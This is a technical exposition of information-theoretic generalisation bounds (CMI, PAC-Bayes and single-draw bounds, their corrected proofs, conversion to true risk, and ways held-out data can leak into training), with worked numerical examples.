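Bounds of this kind are much tighter for the threshold algorithm, whose training loss is always zero and whose CMI is less than 2 bits. With 10,000 training points, the algorithm's average true risk is about 0.01%. The zero-training-loss bound is 0.02%, the fast-rate bound is 0.04%, and the basic bound is 1.7%.

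### An example with 10,000 points and 50 nats

Suppose that n = 10,000 and the CMI is 50 nats, the most a differentially private algorithm with ε = 0.1 could have. The coins hold 6,931 nats in total, so the model reveals less than 1% of that on average. Banerjee and Montúfar use Fano's inequality to bound the chance that an observer with the supersample and the model names every coin correctly. Here that chance is at most 0.73%.

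The average gap is at most √(2 × 50/10,000) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The resulting bound on average true risk depends on the average training loss.

| Average training loss | Basic bound on average true risk | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 21.5% |

The fast-rate bound is better when the average training loss is below 8.5%. If every run ends with zero training loss, the bound for that case lowers the limit to 0.72%.

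The basic bound on the gap stops being useful when the CMI reaches n/2 nats, because the bound is then 1. Here that is 5,000 nats, about 72% of the maximum of 6,931. The zero-training-loss bound stays below 1 until the CMI reaches that maximum.

### From the average gap to the spread

A small average gap could in principle result from large positive gaps in some runs and large negative ones in others. Steinke and Zakynthinou rule this out with a bound on the expected size of the gap regardless of sign,

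E|R − T| ≤ √(2(CMI + log 2)/n),

which is 0.1007 in the example, hardly more than before. They also bound the *second moment*, the average of the squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight:

E[(R − T)²] ≤ (3·CMI + 2)/n.

Here too the proof goes through held-out loss, but the averages of the squares are not equal. Since H fluctuates around R once training is over,

E[(H − T)²] = E[(R − T)²] + E[(H − R)²].

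The squared held-out gap is on average at least as large as the squared generalisation gap, so an upper bound on the average squared held-out gap also bounds the average squared difference between true risk and training error.

*Markov's inequality* converts a second moment into a probability. A non-negative quantity with mean m can reach the value v in at most a fraction m/v of cases, since otherwise its mean would be larger than m. In the example the second moment is at most 152/10,000 = 0.0152, and a gap of 0.2 has a square of 0.04, so

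P(|R − T| ≥ 0.2) ≤ 0.0152/0.04 = 38%.

By this calculation, an algorithm with an average gap of at most 0.1 could have a gap of 0.2 in more than a third of runs. A sharper version of the second-moment bound, which has a free parameter to optimise, lowers that limit to 26% of runs.

Neither version is much help when the failure probability δ must be small. At δ = 5%, the simpler bound allows a gap of up to 0.55, and at 1% it allows any gap at all. Steinke and Zakynthinou acknowledge that these are not high-probability guarantees, because the permitted gap grows like a power of 1/δ instead of its logarithm.

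### What an average can hide

This weakness is not just an artefact of Markov's inequality. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe an algorithm that does something harmless with probability 1 − p and overfits completely with probability p. Suppose p is 2% and the task is to sort images into two equally common classes. In 98% of runs, the algorithm ignores its data and returns a fixed model with a true risk of 10%. In the other 2%, it memorises its 10,000 training images and gives the same answer to every new image.

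The fixed model's training loss is usually within a percentage point of its true risk. The memoriser has a training loss of zero and a true risk of 50%. The average gap is therefore

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01,

while one run in fifty has a gap of 0.5.

The memoriser reveals all 10,000 coins and the fixed model reveals none, so the CMI is 2% of 10,000 bits, or 200 bits (139 nats). The basic bound limits the average gap to 0.17, and the second-moment bound with Markov's inequality limits the chance of a gap of 0.5 or more to 17%. Both are loose here, but no bound that depends only on CMI and n could bring that chance below 2%, because this algorithm fails that often. Steinke and Zakynthinou conclude that CMI bounds cannot guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n, with CMI in bits.

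The same problem can arise at 50 nats, the limit on CMI for the differentially private algorithm above. A learner that memorises everything in one run out of 139 has a CMI of 50 nats, whereas changing one training image barely alters the private algorithm's behaviour in any run. Mutual information is an average, so it can be the same whether an algorithm reveals a little about its training data in every run or everything in a few. Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that running an algorithm repeatedly can almost always raise its probability of success. Without such repetition, guarantees for a single run need a different measure of information, which the next section covers.

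### Objectives that are not averages over single points

So far, the loss on a dataset has been an average of losses on individual points. Many common measures of performance don't have this form, including the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, for a classifier that gives each example a score. AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 1/2. On a dataset, it is the proportion of positive–negative pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. Each point belongs to many such pairs, and flipping one coin in the supersample affects all of them.

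Steinke and Zakynthinou handle this by allowing the objective to be any function of a model and n data points. They replace the loss difference for each row with the most that a single swap can change the objective. Their theorem compares the objective's value on the training half with its value on the held-out half. A separate step, which they call minor, relates the held-out value to the true value. The held-out points are independent of the model, so a standard inequality usually shows that the two values are close.

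For AUC, the result is that the training value differs from the true value by more than ε with probability at most

(48·CMI + 149)/(ε²p(1 − p)n),

where p is now the proportion of positive examples. With a CMI of 50 nats, equal classes and ε = 0.2, this limit drops below 100% only when n exceeds about 255,000. Steinke and Zakynthinou say they made no effort to find tight constants. They get a far better figure for a classifier whose scores separate the training classes perfectly at a fixed cut-off. A positive example then fails to outrank a negative one only if at least one of them is on the wrong side of the cut-off, so a bound on the error rate is enough. The average true AUC is at least

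1 − 1.5·CMI/(n·min(p, 1 − p)),

which is 0.985 for 50 nats, 10,000 points and equal classes.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* extends the approach to measures that search for a worst case after seeing the whole dataset. The main examples are:

- *Multicalibration* error, for a model that forecasts probabilities, is the largest average discrepancy between forecasts and outcomes over a list of subgroups and forecast ranges.
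- *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.
- *Distributionally robust* loss is the highest average loss that an adversary can produce by giving some points more weight than others, within a limit.

The row-by-row argument fails for worst-case measures because the two halves may have different worst cases. For example, the subgroup with the worst forecasts in the training half may not be the worst in the held-out half. Swapping a single pair can also change which subgroup is worst, or the cutoff for the worst 10%.

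Flipping all the coins at once solves this problem, because it exchanges the two halves and reverses the sign of the held-out gap, even when the worst case is chosen separately for each half. For a fixed model, the gap therefore still averages zero over the coins, and the change of measure works as before. The average held-out gap is at most L√(2I), where I is the information that the model's predictions on all 2n points contain about the selector, and L measures how much the objective fluctuates when the coins are random. The information I never exceeds the CMI. For an ordinary average loss, L = 1/√n, which recovers the basic bound.

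With 10,000 points and I = 50 nats, the bound is 0.1 for an average loss, 0.2 for multicalibration error and 0.63 for CVaR over the worst 10%. The CVaR bound is larger because only a tenth of the points determine CVaR, so each swap can change it more. The number of subgroups does not appear in the multicalibration bound, an advantage over methods that must control every subgroup at once.

The paper tests the multicalibration bound on logistic regression with flight data, adding random noise to the fitted parameters so that the information can be calculated accurately. The estimated bound was above the observed gap in every setting and fell below the trivial value of 1 for larger samples, though it remained conservative.

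For these objectives, however, the expected held-out value no longer equals the expected true value. For example, if a classifier has a true risk of 10%, the worst 10% of the data distribution consists entirely of errors, so the true CVaR is 1. In a held-out sample of ten points, the worst 10% is a single point, and there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is an error. The average held-out CVaR is therefore 0.65.

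The bias goes the other way for multicalibration error. The held-out value is on average at least as large as the true one, because even a perfectly calibrated model will usually look miscalibrated for some subgroup of a finite sample. An upper bound on the average held-out value is therefore also an upper bound on the average true value. For CVaR, by contrast, the paper has to add a term proportional to 1/√n for the difference between held-out and true values.

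## What does the bound guarantee for the one model that was trained?

A bound on the average over all possible training runs doesn't provide a guarantee for the one network that was trained. Hellström and Durisi extended the supersample method to bounds that hold with high probability, either for the posterior's average loss (PAC-Bayes) or for one model drawn from it (single-draw). These bounds limit held-out loss, and converting them to bounds on true risk usually adds a term proportional to 1/√n.

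### Two bounds on held-out loss

The correct forms of both bounds are in Hellström and Durisi's paper on neural networks. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, and they allow the prior to depend on all 2n points but not on the coins. In the PAC-Bayes bound, H and T are the posterior's average held-out loss and average training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the coins,

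H ≤ T + √(2(KL + log(√n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. In the single-draw bound, H and T are the losses of the one model W that came out of training, and the probability also covers the draw of W:

H ≤ T + √(2(ι + log(√n/δ))/(n − 1)).

The new quantity ι, the *information density*, is the logarithm of the ratio of W's probability (or probability density) under the posterior to that under the prior. Averaging ι over the posterior gives the KL divergence. If the prior is the exact distribution of models over all coin flips, averaging ι over all the random variables gives the CMI.

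In the threshold example with three pairs, ι varies from run to run. The coins determine the output, so ι is log 2 for the threshold 0.55, which half of the selections produce, log 4 for 0.62, and log 8 for 0.71 and 0.83. Averaging over the selections gives the 1.75 log 2 found earlier. A rare output has a larger bound than a common one because it gives more information about the coins.

This makes the single-draw bound useful for an algorithm that usually behaves well and occasionally fails badly. The earlier learner memorises its 10,000 training images in 2% of runs and returns a fixed model in the rest. When it returns the fixed model, ι is zero and the bound on the held-out gap at δ = 5% is 3.9 percentage points. When it memorises, ι is 6,931 nats and the bound exceeds 1. Anyone who could compute ι would therefore know which kind of run had occurred. The KL term in the PAC-Bayes bound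 averages over both kinds of run. It is 139 nats for every dataset, which gives a bound of 17 points, although the posterior's average gap is only about 1 point.

If an algorithm reveals about the same amount of information in every run, requiring high confidence loosens the bound only slightly. With 10,000 training points and a KL divergence of 50 nats, the PAC-Bayes bound on the held-out gap is 10.7 points at 95% confidence, compared with 10 points for the bound on the average gap.

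### A mistake in the first proof

Hellström and Durisi originally published slightly smaller bounds, with log(1/δ) instead of log(√n/δ) and n instead of n − 1. They report in a footnote to the neural-network paper that the proofs contain an incorrect step, an optimisation over the parameter λ.

The original argument starts from the exponential inequality behind the average bound. For any one value of λ, Markov's inequality turns it into the statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

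λ(H − T) ≤ λ²/(2n) + ι + log(1/δ).

Dividing by λ and choosing its best value would give the smaller bound, but that value depends on ι, which is unknown until the run is over. For each fixed λ, the bound can fail on a set of runs with total probability up to δ, and this set can differ between values of λ. If λ is chosen after the run, the probability that the bound fails for the chosen value can therefore exceed δ.

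The corrected proof avoids λ by working with the square of the gap. For a fixed supersample and a model chosen without reference to the coins, the held-out gap has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1/n (in the technical term, it is *sub-Gaussian*), and this implies

E[exp((n − 1)(H − T)²/2)] ≤ √n.

A change of measure extends the argument to the trained model and introduces the term ι, and Markov's inequality then gives the single-draw bound. For the PAC-Bayes bound, Jensen's inequality first moves the average over the posterior inside the exponential. The correction adds log √n, or 4.6 nats for n = 10,000, to the information term. Hellström and colleagues restate both corrected bounds in their monograph.

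### A guarantee about 2n particular points

The corrected proof fixes the supersample, so only the coin flips and the training are random. The bounds therefore hold for any 2n points, including points that don't share a common distribution. Suppose one person writes 20,000 digits, someone flips coins to select half of them, and an algorithm trains on that half. The bound limits, with probability at least 95%, how much worse the trained model does on the other 10,000 digits, but it implies nothing about other people's handwriting.

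Even when the points come from the right distribution, they may be unrepresentative. Suppose n = 3, all six images in the supersample happen to show a 0, and the algorithm ignores its data and always answers "0". Training loss and held-out loss are zero for all eight selections, and the model contains no information about the coin flips. But if the ten digits are equally common, the model's true risk is 90%. Flipping the coins again would not reveal the problem, because all six images would still show a 0.

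Such a supersample has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. A guarantee on true risk can use that rarity only if its probability is taken over new draws of the supersample as well as new coin flips. The held-out bound holds for every fixed supersample, so it also holds when the supersample is random, but the loss it bounds is still the loss on n particular points.

For each setting in their experiments, Hellström and Durisi repeated the coin flips ten times on one collection of images. The spread of the results therefore reflects variation from the selection and the training, but not from the choice of collection.

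Both sides of the high-probability bound depend on the actual held-out points because, unlike the average bound, it does not average over ghost points. Hellström and colleagues see this as an advantage because a researcher with 2n labelled examples can compute the bound, using all of them to choose a prior.

### Adding a margin for true risk

Hellström and Durisi's conversion theorem takes any high-probability bound on the held-out gap and produces one on the generalisation gap. It appeared in the same paper as the faulty proof but does not use the faulty step. Suppose that for every δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the held-out gap is at most ε(δ) in either direction. Then for losses between 0 and 1, also with probability at least 1 − δ,

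|R − T| ≤ ε(δ/2) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

The proof has three steps.

1. The generalisation gap is the sum of R − H and H − T, so by the triangle inequality |R − T| ≤ |H − T| + |R − H|.
2. The held-out points are fresh draws that played no part in training. Once the model is fixed, its losses on them are independent and have mean R, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, |R − H| is at most √(log(4/δ)/(2n)).
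3. The assumed bound on |H − T| fails with probability at most δ/2, and so does Hoeffding's. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum, δ.

The same proof works for a PAC-Bayes bound. The training data determine the posterior, so given those data, the posterior's average losses on the held-out points are again independent draws whose mean is the posterior's average true risk.

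The added margin does not depend on the model, the algorithm or the amount of information revealed. At δ = 0.05, it is 0.148 for n = 100 and 0.0085 for n = 30,000.

| Held-out points, n | Margin at 95% confidence | Margin at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 points | 20.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 30,000 | 0.85 points | 1.2 points |

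The margin alone can make a good bound useless when the held-out set is small, but it is often minor when the set is large. For example, Hellström and Durisi report a 95% confidence bound of 0.15 on the held-out loss of a randomised network for reading MNIST digits. If n is 30,000, half of MNIST's training set, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence adds 0.0078. The true risk is then at most about 0.158, with 90% confidence because the two 5% failure probabilities add.

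The two failure probabilities need not be equal. Hoeffding's margin grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), so it makes sense to give that step a much smaller failure probability. At 0.001, the margin is 0.0113 and the bound on true risk is about 0.161 at 94.9% confidence. Raising the confidence from 90% to nearly 95% this way loosens the bound by a third of a percentage point.

The conversion from held-out loss to true risk is easy to overlook. Corollary 5 of the neural-network paper, which covers algorithms with zero training loss, gives an average bound, a PAC-Bayes bound and a single-draw bound. Hellström and Durisi describe all three as bounds on "population loss", their term for true risk. This is correct for the average bound, but the formulas for the other two have held-out loss on the left, so a reader who relies on the description would leave out the margin. Corollary 2, the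 corresponding result for algorithms with non-zero training loss, correctly describes the high-probability bounds as bounds on test loss.

Newer work still needs the same step. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, replace KL divergence with other measures of dependence, bound the held-out gap, and cite the 2020 theorem for the conversion, with the same added term. One of their measures, E_γ, compares the real distribution P of supersample, coins and model with the decoupled distribution Q, in which the recorded coins are new flips. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any event under P exceeds γ times its probability under Q. For losses between 0 and 1 and any γ ≥ 0, they prove that

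P(|H − T| ≥ η) ≤ E_γ + 2γ exp(−nη²/2).

This bound works well for the learner that memorises in 2% of runs. With γ = 1, E_γ is almost exactly 0.02, because P and Q differ only in those runs. The chance of a held-out gap of 4 points or more is therefore at most 2.07%, close to the 2% of runs in which the learner fails. Allowing another 2 points for the difference between held-out loss and true risk adds 0.07% to that chance, by Hoeffding's inequality. So the generalisation gap reaches 6 points in at most about 2.1% of runs. The second-moment bound could only limit the chance of a 50-point gap to 17%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tightness of their bounds for practical algorithms needs further numerical study.

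### Noise when there is nothing to learn

A fast-rate bound has an information term proportional to 1/n, but the conversion adds a margin proportional to 1/√n. Suppose an algorithm always has zero training loss, n is 10,000, and the KL divergence from the exact prior is 50 nats. The PAC-Bayes bound for zero training loss is

H ≤ (KL + log(1/δ))/(n log 2),

which is 0.77% at δ = 2.5%. The conversion adds 1.48 points, giving a bound of 2.25% on true risk at 95% confidence. Most of this comes from the margin, and its share would grow with n if the KL divergence stayed the same.

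No proof can remove the 1/√n term in every case. Grünwald and colleagues show this with a class that contains only one predictor. Every algorithm must return that predictor whatever the data, so it cannot overfit and its CMI is zero. The predictor's training loss is still an average of n random losses. If a single loss has standard deviation σ, the central limit theorem implies that for large n the gap R − T is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n.

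For a fixed digit classifier with a true risk of 10%, the loss on a single image has standard deviation σ = 0.3. With 10,000 training images, the gap between training loss and true risk has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and it is larger than that in about a third of samples. Any high-probability bound on the gap must allow for this variation, even for an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns this same classifier. A bound on the average gap doesn't have to, because positive and negative gaps cancel, so fast rates are possible on average.

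Hellström and Durisi nevertheless prove fast-rate bounds that hold with high probability. Like the fast-rate average bound, they multiply the training loss by a constant γ greater than 1:

H ≤ γT + (KL + log(1/δ))/(λn).

In the experiments, γ is 1.795 and λ is 1/2.98. If the fixed classifier's training loss is exactly 10%, the fast-rate bound on its held-out loss at 95% confidence is 18.0%, and the slow-rate bound is 13.9%. Nearly all of the gap between the training loss and the fast-rate bound comes from γ, and it would remain with a million images. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, because the bound includes a fixed allowance of (γ − 1)T, where T is the training loss, and this allowance far exceeds the random error when n is large. The allowance is small only when the training loss is small.

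### When held-out errors are rare

The margin can also shrink in proportion to 1/n if the model makes no errors at all on the held-out points. A fixed model with true risk R gets n fresh points right with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nR). If R is above log(1/δ)/n, this probability is below δ. So after observing zero errors, one can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

R ≤ log(1/δ)/n.

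If the trained model makes no errors on the held-out points, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is 3% for 100 points and 0.01% for 30,000. The two-sided Hoeffding margins at the same confidence level are 13.6 and 0.78 percentage points.

A supersample bound cannot by itself establish that there are no errors on the held-out points, so showing this requires collecting those points and counting the errors. For example, if the training loss is always zero and the KL divergence is zero, the PAC-Bayes bound at 95% confidence still allows an average of log 20/log 2 ≈ 4.3 errors on the held-out points.

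A similar calculation helps when errors are rare but not absent. For a loss x between 0 and 1, convexity gives exp(−ax) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−a))x for any a > 0. Multiplying over the n held-out points and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ (aH + log(1/δ)/n)/(1 − e^(−a)).

With no held-out errors, the bound approaches log(1/δ)/n as a grows. With a = 0.3, chosen in advance, the bound is about 1.16H + 3.86 log(1/δ)/n. In the example with zero training loss and 50 nats, this formula converts the held-out bound of 0.77% into a bound of 1.04% on true risk at 95% confidence, compared with 2.25% from the conversion theorem. The improvement disappears for less accurate models. At a held-out loss of 10%, the extra 16% of H alone adds 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1.5 points that the theorem adds.

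### Bounding true risk directly

Grünwald and colleagues state their bound with true risk on the left-hand side from the outset. Their proof also starts with a fixed supersample and random coins, then lets the supersample vary, and finally averages over the ghost sample while holding the training data fixed. Jensen's inequality allows this averaging inside the exponential, where it turns held-out loss into true risk and the KL term into its average over ghost samples, K̄.

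The same averaging works for the corrected PAC-Bayes bound, since both the square and the exponential are convex. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the posterior's average true risk and average training loss satisfy

R ≤ T + √(2(K̄ + log(√n/δ))/(n − 1)).

The bound has no separate margin for held-out noise, but it still covers the 1/√n fluctuation because log(√n/δ) remains under the square root even when K̄ is zero. Averaging the KL term in this way would also make the wording "population loss" correct for the PAC-Bayes formula in Hellström and Durisi's Corollary 5.

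K̄ requires an average over every ghost sample the data distribution could produce. A researcher with one real held-out set can compute the KL divergence for that set, but not the average. Some algorithms don't require computing the average, because a limit on the divergence holds for every possible supersample. The counting arguments that limit CMI for compression schemes and VC classes also provide this kind of limit. Grünwald and colleagues prove a limit of d log(2n) for a suitable empirical risk minimiser in a class of VC dimension d.

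For thresholds with n = 10,000, for example, the limit is log 20,000, or 9.9 nats. Bounding the generalisation gap directly then gives 5.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, while bounding the held-out gap first and converting gives 7.5. No comparable limit is available for the neural network with the 0.15 bound, so conversion is the practical choice there.

Grünwald and colleagues go further and take the information term out from under the square root when the learning problem is favourable. Write f* for the model in the class with the lowest true risk. Then the gap of any trained model f splits into three parts:

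R(f) − T(f) = [R(f) − R(f*)] − [T(f) − T(f*)] + [R(f*) − T(f*)].

The first two brackets compare f with f*. If the two models have nearly the same risk, their losses may differ on only a few points, and then the comparison has little noise. The third bracket is the gap of one fixed model, as in the one-predictor example, and it fluctuates by about σ/√n however complex the class is.

A *Bernstein condition* makes the idea of a low-noise comparison precise. It requires that, for every model f in the class,

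E[(ℓ(f) − ℓ(f*))²] ≤ B(R(f) − R(f*))^β,

where ℓ(f) is the loss of f on a random point, B is a constant of at least 1, and β lies between 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the condition always holds with β = 0. It holds with β = 1 for squared error on a bounded range, and for the 0–1 loss when the best classifier is in the class and noise flips each label with the same probability below one half.

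For empirical risk minimisation, the resulting bound on R − T has two main parts. The first, the information term, is proportional to (K̄/n)^(1/(2−β)), apart from a term that grows like log log n, so at β = 1 it shrinks like K̄/n. The second is proportional to log(1/δ)/√n and does not involve K̄. In a standard PAC-Bayes bound, the information term would stay under the square root, because label noise keeps the training loss above zero.

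For thresholds with 10% label noise, 10,000 training points and K̄ at most 9.9 nats, K̄/n is at most about 0.1 percentage points and √(K̄/n) at most about 3.1 points. The standard deviation of the best threshold's training loss is 0.3 points. Ignoring constants, the K̄/n term for searching the class is therefore smaller than the noise in measuring the loss of one fixed threshold.

However, the published bound has large constants. At 95% confidence, the part that does not involve K̄ is at least 519/√n, even with the most favourable B. That part alone exceeds 1 until there are about 269,000 training points, whereas Hellström and Durisi's margin at that size is below 0.3 percentage points. The theorem shows how the gap scales with n and K̄, but it gives no usable limit on the error rate of a classifier trained on 30,000 digits.

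The monograph by Hellström and colleagues includes a simplified version of this theorem with the held-out gap on the left-hand side. The original theorem, by Grünwald and colleagues, has the generalisation gap there instead, so it gives a direct guarantee on true risk.

The 1/√n term can disappear when we bound R(f) − R(f*), the gap in risk between the trained model and the best one in its class, instead of R(f) itself. This is because the fluctuation in the training loss of f* drops out. Grünwald and colleagues note that high-probability bounds on this gap can have fast rates when β is positive. So the same 10,000 noisy examples can be enough to find a threshold whose risk is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best, constants aside, while the risk itself remains uncertain by several tenths.

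## When does a low held-out loss stop being evidence of low true risk?

Held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of true risk only if the held-out points had no influence on the model. The inequalities that bound held-out loss remain true even when this condition fails. A researcher can therefore have a valid bound and a held-out loss of zero, but a model that does no better than guessing on new data.

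### Two separate conditions

The bounds in the previous section restrict the prior and the model in different ways:

- The prior may depend on all 2n points, but not on the selector.
- The model may depend on its n training points and on the algorithm's own randomness, but not on the held-out points.

Without the first condition, the bound on held-out loss can be false. For example, if the labels of 2,000 points are fair coin flips, an algorithm that stores its 1,000 training points and guesses on all other inputs has zero training loss and about 50% held-out loss. There are 2^1000 possible training halves, and the best prior that does not depend on the selector gives them equal probability. The KL divergence is then 693 nats, and the bound is above 1. A prior that depended on the selector could put all its probability on the model that training returns. The KL divergence would then be zero,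 and the slow-rate formula would bound held-out loss at 11.4%, even though the actual loss is about 50%.

The proof of the held-out bound doesn't use the second condition. It assumes only that the losses are bounded and that the two halves are symmetric under fair coin flips, so the bound holds regardless of which points the algorithm looked at.

The step from held-out loss to true risk requires the model to be independent of the supersample and the selector, given the training half. Hellström and Durisi state this condition in a footnote to their conversion theorem. Both average and high-probability bounds need it because the step treats the held-out points as fresh draws. The direct bounds on true risk by Grünwald and colleagues also need it, because they average over ghost samples while the posterior stays fixed.

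Papers usually specify in the set-up that the algorithm runs only on the selected sample, as *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) does. In an experiment, all 2n labelled points may sit in one file, so the condition holds only if the code keeps the held-out half from the algorithm.

### A model that memorises all 2n points

A small change to the example breaks the second condition but not the first. Let n = 1,000 again. Labels are fair coin flips independent of the inputs, and no input ever repeats. This time the algorithm stores all 2,000 labelled points, returns the stored label for a stored input, and guesses on any other.

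1. The algorithm produces the same posterior whichever points the coins select. The prior may depend on all 2,000 points, so it can equal the posterior, and the KL divergence is zero.
2. Every point in the supersample is in the store, so T = 0 and H = 0.
3. At δ = 0.05, the slow-rate bound is

   H ≤ 0 + √(2(0 + log(√1000/0.05))/999) ≈ 0.114.

   This is correct, since H is zero.
4. A new input is never in the store, so the model guesses, and R = 0.5.

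The sharper bound for zero training loss puts held-out loss at 0.43% or less, which is also correct. But applying the conversion theorem would then give a true risk of at most 16.6% with 95% confidence, which would be wrong every time. The mistake is in using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a model chosen without the held-out points, when this model has copied their labels. A model chosen without those points would have a 1 in 2^1000 chance of getting all their labels right.

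The information term gives no warning either, because a model that used both halves equally reveals nothing about the selector.

A partial leak does partial damage. If the algorithm stores its training half and a fifth of the held-out points, its held-out loss is about 40% and its true risk is still 50%. A general limit on the average damage follows from the ordinary mutual-information bound, which Hellström and Durisi restate for losses between 0 and 1. That bound concerns the gap between true risk and the loss on points the model has learned from. Applied to the held-out half, it gives

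E[R − H] ≤ √(J/(2n)),

where J is the information that the model contains about the held-out points, given the training points. When the second condition holds, J is zero. The full memoriser has copied 1,000 random labels, so J is at least 693 nats and the limit is at least 0.59, which allows for the actual difference of 0.5.

### Training against a bound whose prior used the held-out points

One way to train a model is to search for the posterior that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. With a supersample prior, this method leaks information about the held-out labels, because the KL term pulls the posterior towards a prior that may already have learned them. In the coin-flip example, a prior can put all its probability on models that store the full 2,000 points. Minimising the bound then selects that prior as the posterior, since its training loss and KL divergence are both zero. Starting training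 from the prior's average weights would leak the labels in the same way.

Hellström and Durisi write that optimising the bound directly "does not appear to be feasible" in their setting. They don't explain why, but the leak is a sufficient reason. In their experiments, they trained each network on its half of the data without using the prior.

When this leak occurs, the training loss, the held-out loss and the KL divergence are all low, just as they are when learning succeeds. New labelled points would expose the leak. If there are none, it can help to replace the held-out labels with random ones before fitting anything, then run the whole procedure, including any fitting of the prior. If only the training half influences the model, its error rate on the random labels should be near 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With two classes and 1,000 held-out points, an error rate below 45% would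 be more than three standard deviations from chance.

One fix is to train without the prior and compute the bound afterwards. Training to minimize a bound requires a prior built without the points used to compute the bound's loss, as in the method described below.

### Stopping and tuning on the full supersample

Many leaks are less direct. For example, someone trains a network on the correct half, saves a copy after each of 100 passes through the data, and keeps the copy with the lowest loss on the full supersample. If all 100 copies fit the training half perfectly, this is the same as choosing the one with the lowest held-out loss. The same thing happens when someone chooses between learning rates or architectures this way.

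With coin-flip labels and n = 1,000, each network's held-out loss would have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent losses would average about 46%, even though every network's true risk is 50%.

This leak is much smaller than memorisation because the held-out points affect only which network is chosen from a list. A choice among 100 networks carries at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so the formula above limits the average understatement of true risk to 4.8 percentage points for n = 1,000 and 1.5 for n = 10,000. This limit assumes that each network on the list depends only on the training half, so it no longer applies if the held-out points also enter the gradient updates.

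The symptom is a loss that rises when the chosen network meets new data, usually by more when the search was longer. The clean repair is to set aside part of the training half for these decisions and leave the held-out half alone. Alternatively, one can keep the search and widen the margin between held-out loss and true risk. By the union bound, Hoeffding's inequality holds for all K candidates at once with a margin of

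√(log(2K/δ)/(2n)).

At δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound on the gap between held-out loss and true risk is 4.3 percentage points for one network and 6.4 for 100. K, the number of candidates, must include those that were rejected. Counting them is easy for 100 saved networks, but hard when a researcher looks at the held-out loss, thinks of a new architecture and tries again, because then there is no list of candidates to count.

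### Tuning the prior's variance

Adjusting the prior after training is legitimate, but it weakens the guarantee. In their network experiments, Hellström and Durisi used normal distributions over the weights as prior and posterior. They centred the prior on the average weights of ten networks, each trained on a different set of n points from the supersample, chosen by position in the list without using the coins.

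To set the prior's standard deviation, they found a starting value from the full supersample, formed a grid of 27 values around it, and took the one that gave the smallest bound. The training loss and the KL divergence in that bound both depend on the coins, so the chosen prior depends slightly on the selector, which breaks the first condition.

Hellström and Durisi corrected for this with a union bound. They had 27 possible priors and two kinds of bound, slow-rate and fast-rate, so they required all 54 bounds to hold simultaneously. Allowing each a failure probability of 0.05/54, or about 0.09%, keeps the overall confidence at 95% and adds log 54, about 4 nats, to the information term. For n = 30,000 and a KL divergence of 300 nats, this would raise the slow-rate bound on the held-out gap from 14.3 to 14.4 percentage points.

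The choice of prior does not change the model. The posterior's variance is set separately, by checking how much noise the network could tolerate on its training half. The held-out points therefore remain fresh, and the conversion from held-out loss to true risk is still valid.

### Duplicated examples

An algorithm can obey both conditions and still have access to the held-out data if the data contain copies. In the extreme case, each row of the supersample holds the same labelled point twice, so an algorithm that stores only its training half also has every held-out label. If the labels are random coin flips, its held-out loss is zero and its true risk is 50%. Its CMI is also zero, because the stored points are the same whichever copy in each row is used for training. The held-out bound still holds, since it is valid for any fixed 2n points. The example violates the assumption that the points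 are independent draws.

More often the copies are scattered across rows. If every point has one copy in some other row, each held-out point has a 50% chance that its copy is in the training half. The algorithm gets the points whose copies are in training right and guesses on the others, so its held-out loss is about 25%.

This leak is easier to spot than the others. One can search the training half for a close match to each held-out point, then compute the held-out loss separately for points with and without a match. In the example, the error rate is 0% for points with a match and 50% for those without. Removing copies before flipping the coins fixes the leak, provided that any rotated or cropped versions of images are created afterwards, from the training half alone. When the data distribution itself produces repeats, remembering the right answer does lower true risk. For example, if users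 often type the same search query, new users will type it too.

Near-copies can come from a shared source, such as several digits by one writer or several scans of one patient. Splitting by digit puts most writers in both halves, so held-out loss measures performance on new digits by writers already in the training half. To measure performance on new writers, one can treat each writer as a single data point, whose loss is the average over that writer's digits, and use the coin flips to select whole writers. The guarantee can become much looser because there are fewer data points. If 200 people wrote 20,000 digits, n falls from 10,000 to 100, and Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence grows from 1.4 to 13.6 points.

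### Training the prior on part of the data

An older way to get a well-informed prior is to train it on some of the data. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor did this in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2007), then used the rest to compute a standard PAC-Bayes bound, which applies directly to true risk. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) calls this a major technique for designing good priors.

Let N be the total number of labelled points, m the number that the prior uses, and k = N − m the number left over. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a version due to Andreas Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

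kl(T_k‖R) ≤ (KL + log(2√k/δ))/k.

Here T_k is the posterior's average loss on the k remaining points, R is its average true risk, and kl(q‖p) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p.

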